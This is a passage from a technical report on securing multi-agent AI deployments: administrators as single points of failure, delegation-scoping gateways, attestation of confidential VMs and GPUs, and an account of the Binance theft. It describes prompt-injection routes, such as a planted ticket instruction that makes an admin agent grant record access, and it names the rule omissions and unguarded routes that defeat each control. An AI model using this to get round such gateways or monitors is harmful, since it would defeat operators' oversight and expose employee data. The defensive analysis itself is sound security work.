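One choice is to fix the list of agents. With five agents, ten objects and three kinds of right, the matrix has 150 yes-or-no entries and about 10^45 possible states, too many to check individually. The enterprise can instead make a cautious estimate by assuming that nobody ever withdraws a right. The commands only test whether rights are present, so an extra right never blocks a command. A program can apply every possible command until the matrix stops changing, which takes at most 150 additions. It may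 report leaks that timely withdrawals would have prevented, but it will not miss any real ones.

When agents can create other agents, the natural rule is that a child may hold only rights that its parent holds, and that nobody can add more later. A right can then pass only from parent to child. The analysis still covers only rights, not information, so the matrix does not change when the analyst pastes an employee's name into a message.

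### Six administrators of one deployment

The IT administrator in the earlier table is the most obvious person who can change the compliance application's permissions, but a realistic deployment has at least six administrators, most of them at other companies.

| Administrator | What it controls | What it could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | The machines the agents run on | On an ordinary server, read the records from memory or rewrite the code that checks permissions |
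| Identity provider | Logins for staff and agents | Issue a valid login in the analyst's name to someone else |
| Agent registry | The directory in which agents find each other | List an impostor as the retrieval agent and receive the analyst's requests |
| Policy author | The rules on who may do what | Allow the analyst to send email to any address |
| Tool provider | The code and answers behind a tool | Keep a copy of every query, or return text that misleads the agents |
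| Agent with admin rights | Whatever a person has delegated to it | Grant rights to another agent because a message asked it to |

For most of these, the failure of just one is enough to break the secrecy of the records. If each of the six independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 5.9%, not counting any ordinary agents. The registry is less dangerous if agents check a signature on whatever it returns, but someone then has to control the signing key. Whoever controls the release of keys arguably deserves a row in the table too. The policy author can do harm by accident, because a badly written rule has the same effect as a malicious one.

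Outside attackers target administrators because compromising one gives them so much access. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe companies that manage privileged logins for others as a primary target of Silk Typhoon, a state-sponsored espionage group. A provider can also do great damage by accident. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty automatic update from the security vendor, at between $5.4 billion and $10 billion.

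A stranger may be able to control an agent with admin rights by planting an instruction in a support ticket, whereas bribing a cloud engineer or breaking into an identity provider takes money or skill. An enterprise might give an agent these rights for routine tasks, such as resetting passwords or setting up accounts for new staff. If the agent can also grant access to employee records, anyone who can send it text may be able to make it grant that access.

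### Separation of duties and its price

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or program can complete it. For example, one employee might write a permission rule while another has to approve it before it takes effect. Dual approval applies the same idea to a single action, such as a large payment that needs two signatures. A second approver, like the release agent in the compliance application, increases the number of parties needed from one to two.

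A rule that requires a second approval also has to cover changes to the rule itself. If the IT administrator can switch off the second approval, perhaps through a forgotten emergency account, the administrator can still act alone. So can anyone who can create a second user account and use it to approve their own request.

Some older schemes base permissions on what someone has already done. Under the Chinese Wall policy, designed for financial firms, a consultant who has opened one bank's files loses access to its competitors' files. Muruaga points out that such rules restrict access to objects or roles, while an agent system also needs limits on combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email.

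Human approval is slow. Suppose the agents take 2,000 actions a day and 2% of them need approval from two people, who spend three minutes each. That takes four hours of staff time a day, while the agents wait. An approver who sees forty routine requests a day may also well stop reading them. In *Faramesh*, a paper written for a company that develops an authorisation layer for agents, Fatmi (2026) argues that people cannot review every action at the speed agents work. Fatmi's prototype checked an action in a median of about two milliseconds, so ordinary code can check everything and leave the few serious cases to people.

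Muruaga's design selects those cases with a score, a weighted sum of ratings for how irreversible an action is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. An action that scores above a threshold needs an approval that works only once and only for that exact action. In tests on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, refusing every action that needed approval lowered the completion rate for user tasks by 13.9 percentage points. With simulated human approval, the loss was 8.6 points. A simulated approver answers immediately, so these figures don't include time spent waiting for approval.

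### Narrowing authority at each handover

Three schemes from August 2026 try to control permissions when agents delegate. All three use ordinary code between the agents and their tools to decide what to allow, so a misled model still gets only the access the rules permit.

In *Bounded Agents*, each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is worked out from the parent's scope S₁ and the limits set for the child's role S₂:

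S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The child gets only the resources R, actions A and data classes D that appear on both lists. It inherits the forbidden combinations X from both. A gateway outside the model calculates the child's scope, so no agent can give itself a wider one.

Each chain of agents also has a budget with six ceilings, including limits on how many times agents may delegate and how many irreversible actions they may take. Another ceiling limits the "blast radius". The enterprise gives every resource a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and each use counts that score against the ceiling. For example, the analyst has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.4 when it delegates to the retrieval agent, whose ceiling is 0.8. The retrieval agent inherits the 0.4 already used, so it has 0.4 left and can reach only resources that are in its scope and have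 a score of 0.4 or less.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one delegation to the next, because the scope cannot widen, the ceiling cannot rise, and the amount used cannot fall. The last condition is essential because if the retrieval agent started with no recorded use, it would have 0.8 available and could reach a resource with a score of 0.7 that the analyst could not. The theorem also allows the limit to stay the same at every step, so a careless configuration can satisfy it without reducing anything.

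The guarantee that "harm never increases" applies only within a single chain of delegation. If the analyst delegates to two agents in parallel, each could use the whole remaining budget unless the gateway tracks their combined use. More seriously, the guarantee covers only what a compromised agent can do with its own rights. A compromised retrieval agent can still return answers that mislead the analyst, which has a wider scope. The limits on the analyst then have to contain the damage.

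Those limits include the forbidden combinations of actions. If the rules forbid reading confidential data and sending outside email in the same session, the gateway blocks the email once an agent has read confidential data, whichever agent tries to send it. Muruaga tested this by assuming the model would attempt the attacker's action and checking whether the gateway blocked it. On the public benchmark InjecAgent, the rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The proof that the method works assumes that the person writing the list has included every dangerous combination.

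In the same benchmark, 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one permitted action, such as a harmful payment by an agent allowed to make payments, still succeeded. An attacker can also read in one session and send in another, because the gateway starts a new record for each session. The rule also conflicts with the compliance analyst's job, which requires reading confidential records and emailing summaries of them to an auditor. The enterprise could make an exception and lose the protection for that combination, or have a separate program that sees only the finished summaries send them.

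*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for large companies, where rules come from the platform, the team, the user and the individual agent. When rules conflict, the algebra picks the least restrictive combination that satisfies all of them. When one agent calls another, the called agent gets the stricter of the two security profiles, can use only the tools allowed to both, and takes on any requirement for human approval. This prevents an agent from passing a sensitive request to one with looser rules. In the evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy, so about one violation in twenty got past it, though none involved a called agent with looser rules than its caller. Agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

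*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) addresses what can go wrong between approval and action. Suppose an employee approves one reimbursement email with a particular attachment. A compromised agent could then swap the attachment. Or the email might go out but the confirmation get lost, and the agent would send it again. AID-Guard compares the request with the approved version just before the action. If the outcome is unclear, it keeps the approval reserved and permits a replacement only after establishing that the original had no effect and blocking any late delivery.

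When the attacker fully controlled the agent, AID-Guard stopped all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. But in a separate test of everyday tasks, its strictest version, which requires the user to approve each exact action, lowered the task success rate by 35 to 44 percentage points. Few companies would accept that reduction for everyday work, although some might accept it for payments.

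All three schemes have other components, rather than the language model, decide what the model may do.

| Scheme | What it still trusts | An omission that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Agents* | Identity provider, the programs that decide and enforce, signed policy, approval service, audit store, key management | A dangerous combination missing from the list |
| Policy algebra | Existing login and basic permission systems; in practice also the runtime and the people who write the profiles | A rule that nobody wrote at any level |
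| AID-Guard | Approval screen and its signing key, registries, the code that interprets requests, the store of current permissions and its clock, the gateway that holds the outside credentials, the host machine | A route to the outside service that bypasses the gateway |

According to Tong and colleagues, someone who steals the key for confirming a user's presence can fake that confirmation but can't forge the original approval. Someone who takes over the gateway or the permission store defeats the core guarantee. They also say that their prototype checks only the routes on a list kept by a maintainer and doesn't look for routes missing from it.

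This is usually still a good trade, because a gateway is far simpler than a language model and persuasion doesn't work on it. But AID-Guard explicitly trusts the host that the gateway runs on. On a rented machine, an operator who can rewrite the gateway's memory can override any of its decisions.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of gaining access. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded an infected developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that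 contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. If that is right, the thieves didn't need the keys, because the signing service held them and signed the thieves' withdrawals when the requests came with valid credentials. While they could request signatures, the thieves could withdraw funds as if they held the keys themselves.

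Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasizes the June infection. The engineer was trying to install a popular tool for "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language instructions. A malicious advertisement led the engineer to a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The AI tool was the reason for the download, but no AI-written code played a part in that infection, and any popular program could have served as bait.

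Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues instead in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim's own AI helped the attacker. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and Segal says "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious behaviour in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in how companies understand fake interviews. But the list fits the sequence Constantin reports.

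The internal tool's importance depends on what it was allowed to do. If its own rights extended to the wallet developers' computers, it was effectively an administrator, and it let the thieves spread from one compromised laptop to three. In that case, narrower rights would have stopped the attack on 20 October. If the engineer's own login already gave the same access, the tool mostly saved the thieves some time. Either way, the permissions probably mattered more than the tool's intelligence, since a simple script with the same rights would also have been useful to the thieves.

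Requiring two people to approve large withdrawals might have stopped the theft, but only if the second approver worked in a different part of the company from the wallet developers, on a machine that their tools couldn't reach. By the end of 20 October, the attackers controlled three engineers' computers, at least two of which belonged to wallet developers, so two approvers from that team could both have been compromised. The second approver would also have needed the power to delay a payment, because the thieves emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes.

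## How hardware attestation works, step by step

The enterprise can run the permission gateway in a trusted execution environment (TEE) to stop the cloud operator from rewriting it. A TEE is a region that the processor protects so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs in it. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

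Suppose the enterprise moves the analyst agent and its permission gateway into a CVM on the rented server. Before sending any employee records, the enterprise wants proof that the CVM is genuine and contains the right software. Remote attestation, which is hardware attestation to a distant party, provides that proof.

### Who does what

The standard terms come from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

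| Role | What it does | In the compliance application |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a signed report about itself | The rented machine and the CVM on it |
| Endorser | Vouches for the key that signs the evidence | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The enterprise's software team |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the expected values | A checking service that the enterprise chooses |
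| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The enterprise's program that sends the records |

Evidence is complicated, and a 2026 draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to interpret it. This is why a separate verifier does so, although *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that one party can be both verifier and relying party. Someone also has to act on the result. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs results "in a place nobody checks".

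### Measuring software before it runs

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration, recorded when it loads. The processor keeps measurements in special registers that start at zero. Software cannot write a value of its choice to one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which joins the old value to the new component's hash and hashes the result:

new = H(old || H(component))

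Intel's CVMs use this formula with SHA-384, a hash function with a 384-bit output, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023).

Before starting the next component, each component hashes it and extends the register with the hash. If an attacker has replaced the third component, the second one records the replacement's hash before the replacement runs, and the replacement cannot undo this. No earlier component exists to measure the first one, so the relying party has to trust it without a measurement. *SoK* (2022), a survey of TEEs, calls this first component the root of trust for measurement. On an AMD server, it is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before them and later hashes each CVM page by page while building it.

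A toy example shows how the register exposes a changed file. Each component has a two-digit fingerprint in place of a real hash. Extending the register means multiplying its old value by 7, adding the fingerprint and keeping the last two digits. If the old value is 42 and the operating system's fingerprint is 17, the register holds 11 after the operating system loads, because 7 × 42 + 17 = 311.

| Component loaded | Fingerprint | Register with the expected software | Register with an altered gateway |
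|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 00 | 00 |
| Boot firmware | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Operating system | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Gateway program | 88 (altered version: 51) | 65 | 28 |
| Permission rules | 35 | 90 | 31 |

Someone at the cloud operator has changed one line of the gateway program so that it lets every email through. The correct permission rules load afterwards, but the register still ends at 31 instead of 90. The final value also depends on the loading order, so loading the original rules before the original gateway would give 72.

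Two digits are far too few for real use. The attacker could also keep editing the rules file until its fingerprint came out as 94, which would bring the register back to 90. About one version in a hundred would work. With SHA-384, finding such a file would take around 2^384 attempts.

The measurement covers only what someone arranged to measure. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists the contents of a typical launch measurement on AMD: the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, a small startup file system, and the initial state of the processor. The list does not include files that the CVM later reads from disk or code that it downloads. The gateway and its rules must therefore be part of the startup image, or software in that image must check their hashes before loading them. Intel's design has one measurement register for the initial build and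 four more that software can extend while the CVM runs.

### A fresh signature from the chip

The operator could keep a report from last month, when the machine was running the right software, and present it again today. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it never reuses. The CVM passes the nonce to the chip and asks for a report. The report contains the measurements, the chip's firmware version, various security settings and a field that the caller fills in, here with the nonce. The chip signs the report with its attestation key, and the signed report is the evidence. Nobody could have predicted the nonce, so the chip must have signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce.

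On AMD, the caller-chosen field holds 64 bytes. It can also carry a hash of the public key the CVM uses for encrypted connections, which helps the enterprise check that its connection ends inside the CVM.

A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. AMD's launch measurement describes the software as it was when the CVM started, which may have been weeks ago. If an attacker has since broken into the CVM's operating system through a bug, the chip will still sign the same measurement. Intel's runtime registers would show the change only if software in the CVM had recorded it.

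The attestation key is a private key tied to one particular chip. AMD burns a secret into each processor at the factory, and the Secure Processor derives the key from that secret and the firmware version. A firmware update therefore produces a new key, and knowing the key for one version doesn't let anyone calculate the key for another. Intel's TDX platform adds a step, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. A small protected program called the quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key, which is itself signed by a key that Intel has certified.

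### What the verifier checks

A valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip, but the chip could still be running an attacker's software. Asad and colleagues describe a longer series of checks for AMD, and the main ones also apply to other platforms.

| Check | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead from the attestation key to the chip maker's root key, and the maker has revoked none of them | The key may not belong to a genuine chip, or is no longer safe |
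| The signature matches the report | Someone has altered the report |
| The report contains the right nonce | The report may be a replay |
| The firmware version is recent enough | The machine may have a known security flaw |
| Debug mode is off | The operator may be able to inspect the CVM |
| The measurements match the reference values | The CVM loaded different software |

The altered machine in the toy example passes every check but the last. The chip is genuine, the nonce is correct and the report is unaltered, but the verifier finds 31 instead of the expected 90. It reports a failure, and the enterprise withholds its records. If the machine had passed, the enterprise could have sent the records or given the CVM a key to decrypt them.

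Verifiers can make mistakes at any of these steps. Asad and colleagues recommend keeping a local copy of the chip maker's root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded key and then forge everything that depends on it. The verifier also needs to set its own minimum firmware version, because AMD's chips block rollback below a certain version, but an operator can still choose an older version above that floor.

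The software team calculates the reference values before deployment, which works only if it can rebuild every component byte for byte. If the build process inserts a timestamp into a file, for example, the measurement changes. AMD offers an alternative in which the owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the chip aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs. The verifier can then accept any software signed by an approved key without tracking each version, but whoever holds that key decides which software is approved.

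A match also does not show whether the software is good. Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. It suggests publishing the deployed software and keeping a tamper-resistant public log of releases. The log cannot guarantee that anyone reads the code, but it makes it hard for an operator to hide a malicious version after deploying it.

### Why the signature depends on isolated memory

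Without memory isolation, the operator could load the correct software, let the chip sign the report, and then rewrite the gateway in memory. The report would accurately identify the software that was loaded, but it would be useless as evidence of what was running after the change.

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can read and change all of their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP prevents this partly through encryption. The Secure Processor creates a separate key for each confidential virtual machine (CVM) and never gives it to the hypervisor. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, and the hardware encrypts it before writing it to the memory chips. When a CVM pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of its processor registers.

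Even with encryption, the hypervisor could rearrange data that it cannot read. For example, it might restore an old encrypted copy of the gateway's rules from before the enterprise withdrew a permission. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, which CVM owns the page, the address where it belongs, and whether the CVM has accepted it. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's private pages. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the table won't show it as accepted, so the next attempt to read that address causes an error. The CVM should then shut down, because accepting the new page would let the attack succeed.

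The operator can still observe timing and, to some extent, which memory pages the CVM uses. Anything the CVM writes to disk or sends over a network leaves the protected memory, so the software inside has to encrypt it first.

### What each platform encloses

The main platforms all keep the host's operating system and hypervisor out of the protected region. They differ in how much of the customer's software goes into it.

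| Platform | What it encloses | Code that stays trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of an application | The enclosed parts, plus Intel's low-level processor code and quoting enclave |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system, plus Intel's TDX Module, its loaders and the quoting enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, plus the Secure Processor's firmware and AMD's low-level processor code |
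| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | Everything in the realm, plus the firmware that manages realms |
| Nvidia confidential GPUs | GPU memory and the computation on it | The GPU's firmware and driver, plus everything trusted on the CPU side |

Forough and colleagues consider SGX the narrowest boundary and recommend it for especially sensitive components, such as code that handles credentials. The permission gateway would be a good candidate. They find SGX cumbersome for complete agents because its protected memory is limited and moving in and out of the enclosed parts adds overhead. SGX can hold large programs, though. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) ran Llama 2 language models with up to 70 billion parameters on processors protected by SGX and TDX.

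TDX and SEV-SNP suit existing agent software better, since a company can move a whole virtual machine with few changes. But they also have a larger TCB, so a flaw anywhere in the CVM's operating system could expose the employee records, even if the analyst and the gateway have no bugs. AMD reduces this problem with four privilege levels inside the CVM. A small service module at the highest level can hold secrets that a compromised operating system at a lower level cannot read.

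Chip makers also supply software. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that the TDX Module can read and write a CVM's memory, so a flaw in the module could be as serious as one in a hypervisor. Intel gives the module a security version number, which the verifier can compare with the minimum it accepts. Arm CCA is newer than the Intel and AMD platforms, and Forough and colleagues found that most of its uses for agents were still research prototypes.

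### Extending protection to the GPU

Large language models normally run on graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory. If only the CPU is protected, the model's weights and the employee records in its prompt are exposed as soon as they reach the GPU. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode that protects this data. According to *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads, such a GPU must be paired with a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines (CVMs), and the CPU anchors the attestation.

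In principle, an accelerator could work without a protected CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which data stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, so the host only forwards it. In Nvidia's design, software in the CVM handles the data unencrypted and encrypts it again for the GPU, so the CVM's whole operating system remains in the TCB.

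Nvidia has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process from experiments and patents. The Nvidia driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The driver puts encrypted data in unprotected shared memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it in a protected part of its own memory. A firewall stops the host from reading that protected memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers' 16 megabytes of address space on an H100, 7.94% of reads returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and Nvidia has not documented what they do.

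The GPU signs a report with its attestation key, which it derives from a factory-installed secret and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates connects this key to Nvidia's root key. The report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference files downloaded from Nvidia. So for the GPU, Nvidia both certifies the key and supplies the expected values.

A GPU report alone could come from any genuine GPU in confidential mode, so the enterprise also needs to link the report to its own CVM. Gu and colleagues describe a process in which a program inside the CVM checks the GPU. If the CPU's measurement covers that program, the enterprise can rely on it to reject a GPU that fails the check. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) links the two reports more directly. It places the GPU's report in the caller-chosen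 field of the CPU's report, so the CPU's signature covers both. Such fields are small, so a longer document is usually included as a hash. With either method, the driver's encrypted session must be with the same GPU that signed the report. Otherwise the operator could present one GPU and connect another.

### How much slower is it?

The slowdown ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software and the workload. The table gives the loss of throughput, which is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the system processes per second. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The figures for the B200, a later Nvidia GPU, come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

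| Model and size | Hardware and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | One H100, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | One H100, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | One B200, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | One B200, modified serving software | About 1% typically, 6.5% at worst |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | One B200, standard serving software | 2–3% |
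| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight B200s, long answers (2,048 tokens) | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight B200s, short answers (256 tokens) | 14.4% |
| Training two models of 41 and about 43 billion | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for the two H100 tests because they divide the difference by the confidential figure, while the percentages in the table come from dividing by the normal figure. Users also waited 21.8% longer for the first token of an answer with the smaller model and 27.8% longer with the larger one. On the H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured smaller losses of 4–8%, which shrank as they gave the GPU longer inputs and more requests at once.

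The delay comes mainly from communication between the CPU and GPU, not from encrypted memory. Asad and Grunseid found that computation on the GPU ran at almost normal speed, but each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, and throughput fell by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this added time. The 34–39% loss had a related cause: the GPU had to wait for each new token to be copied back to the CPU before it could continue. In normal mode, the GPU keeps working during the copy, and the modified software restored this overlap.

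When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the traffic between them. How much this reduces performance depends on how the model is divided. When MiniMax-M2.7 was split so that the GPUs had to exchange results within each layer, the performance loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as inputs lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a 397-billion-parameter model divided in a way that avoided most of this traffic, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

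Model size is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown. Wang and colleagues saw a larger slowdown with their larger model, but they tested only two models and did not trace the cause. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field that benefits from low figures, although they also publish unfavorable ones. Their results suggest that agents may slow down more than chatbots, since agents often read long inputs and reply with a short tool call. They did not measure how long it takes to start and attest a CVM, which could matter for a system that launches many short-lived agents.

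### Which assumptions go, and which replace them

Attestation and isolation together mean that the enterprise no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the cloud's management software or the staff who run them to keep records in memory secret. It relies instead on four assumptions that Forough and colleagues state for confidential agent systems.

| Assumption | Whom or what the enterprise trusts |
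|---|---|
| The hardware's root of trust, measurement and attestation work as specified | The chip makers, including their factories, firmware and root keys |
| The measured code is the code that the relying party intends to trust | Everyone who wrote or built the software in the CVM, and whoever supplies the reference values |
| Nobody can break the standard cryptography | The algorithms, which the enterprise already relied on |
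| The verifier correctly checks the results, freshness and policy before anyone releases secrets or accepts delegated work | The verifier and the people who set its rules |

A failure in any single row can be enough to break the security guarantee. An attacker with a leaked root key could forge evidence for a fake CVM, and a careless verifier might accept evidence from the wrong software. Accepting these risks instead of trusting a cloud company's staff is still usually a good trade for the enterprise, because it can inspect its own software and choose its verifier but has little insight into how the cloud company supervises its staff.

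The enterprise must still trust the operator to some extent. The operator can still prevent a summary from arriving by Friday. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the operator as the party running the hypervisor, but relies on the same company not to attack the running chips physically. If the enterprise uses the operator's own service as its verifier, a dishonest operator could also approve a machine that should have failed. Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, in which case the operator and the chip maker are the same company.

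Trust also becomes more concentrated. While a malicious administrator at one cloud company threatens that company's customers, a flaw in a widely used processor can expose customers of every cloud that uses it. If all of the enterprise's agents run on that processor, the flaw can break their protection at the same time.

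## Attesting a group of agents instead of one machine

A machine's evidence covers only the software on that machine, but an answer from the compliance application depends on a chain: the analyst, the retrieval agent and the fraud-scoring service. Even if each runs in its own confidential virtual machine (CVM) and successfully checks the next one's evidence before sending it anything, the enterprise has seen evidence only from the analyst.

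### Why checks between neighbours don't add up

If A has verified B and B has verified C, a user who deals only with A knows at most that B accepted C, and B may have lower standards than the user. The retrieval agent might accept a machine with outdated firmware that the enterprise would have rejected. It might also check one machine and then send the query to another.

The evidence also gets older as it passes along the chain. Checking takes time, so agents tend to reuse results. If each party accepts results up to an hour old, the retrieval agent may vouch for a machine it checked an hour ago, the analyst may repeat this an hour later, and the enterprise may act on it an hour after that. The evidence is then three hours old, although no party broke the one-hour rule.

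According to Forough and colleagues, whether the user can trust C depends on what the claims mean, how delegation works, and whether anyone gave B the authority to vouch for others. The enterprise could avoid these questions by checking every machine itself, but it would have to know which machines are involved, and A2A hides what lies behind another company's agent. It would also need the expected measurements of that company's software.

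The enterprise can extend its trust along the chain if the measured software of both the analyst and the retrieval agent includes ordinary code that refuses to contact any agent whose measurement isn't on a built-in list. By checking the analyst, the enterprise would then learn that the analyst contacts only an approved retrieval agent, which in turn contacts only an approved fraud-scoring service.

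Built-in lists are awkward to maintain, though. When the fraud-scoring company fixes a bug, its agent's measurement changes. The retrieval agent then needs a new list, which changes its own measurement, so the analyst needs a new list too. In a chain of ten agents, a patch to the last one changes all ten measurements. Two agents that contact each other can't use built-in lists, because each one's measurement would depend on the other's. A separate list, signed with a key that every agent accepts, solves both problems, but whoever holds the key then decides which software is approved.

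### What compound attestation would have to carry

Compound attestation is a single verifiable claim that covers a whole chain of agents and tools. With it, the enterprise could judge the chain by its own standards instead of relying on each agent's assessment of the next. The claim needs at least four parts.

| Part | What it has to establish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which software, model and settings each agent has, on which machine, and who runs it | An agent with a different system prompt passes as the approved one |
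| Freshness | That each machine's evidence is recent enough for this task | Someone reuses evidence from before a compromise |
| Delegation scope | What each agent may do, and on whose behalf | An agent acts with more authority than the agent that called it |
| Revocation | That nobody has withdrawn a key, permission or software version used in the chain | A stolen key or a flawed version keeps working |

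The claim also has to tie the evidence to the answer. Otherwise, an agent could attach valid evidence from an approved machine and get its answer from somewhere else. One solution is for each agent to sign the request and the answer with a key that appears in its evidence.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the trained model, the agent's configuration, the running instance and the authority delegated to it. Thousands of instances may share one configuration, so a hash of the software can't tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues argue that enforcing an instance's uniqueness requires binding it to hardware.

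OAuth handles a single delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying longer chains. There is more agreement on the rule such a standard should enforce: authority may only shrink at each step. *Bounded Agents* follows this rule, as does Microsoft's specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, which also requires a system to deny access whenever an identity check fails. Forough and colleagues found no complete scheme that combines delegation scope with the other parts and is quick to check.

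### Omega: many agents in one CVM

A chain of agents is easiest to attest when all the agents run on one machine. Bodea and colleagues designed a system called Omega that runs an application's agents together in a single CVM. Giving each agent its own CVM is slow and wasteful. In their tests, a CVM took about 18 seconds to boot, which could be longer than a short-lived helper agent needs to finish its job. AMD's design also limits a server to roughly 500 CVMs.

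Agents that share a CVM no longer have a hardware boundary between them and the software that supervises them. Omega restores that boundary with three of AMD's four privilege levels.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the highest | Trusted monitor | Records measurements and controls which memory the lower levels can reach |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Start agents, enforce policy, and handle storage, network traffic and the GPU |
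| 2 | Agents and the language-model service | Work in their own memory and ask level 1 for everything else |

All agents run at level 2, so the privilege levels don't separate them. The platform instead uses page tables, which operating systems normally use to give each program its own memory. Agents have no direct access to the network and must go through the orchestrator to call a tool or message another agent.

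The policy engine is part of the orchestrator, so a misled agent can't switch it off. Its rules can limit which tools an agent may call, with what arguments and how many times. A rule for the compliance application might let the analyst call the email tool only with the auditor's address. The engine blocks calls to any tool the rules don't cover, and it can ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

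Bodea and colleagues tested the engine with five kinds of planted instruction. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without rules and in none with them, although for one kind of attack the rule only required user confirmation. The researchers wrote a suitable rule for each attack, so the test shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not that an administrator would think of the right ones. The rules also helped agents recover. The best of the three models tested made the correct tool call in 81% of attacked tasks with the rules and 71% without them, compared with 99% when there was no attack.

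### Measuring only what has changed

Omega's attestation is "differential", meaning that it measures new or changed components and reuses earlier measurements of everything else. It works in three stages.

1. When the CVM starts, the hardware measures the monitor. The firmware and the platform load next, and the boot stops if their measurements don't match reference values stored in the monitor. The platform also checks the GPU.
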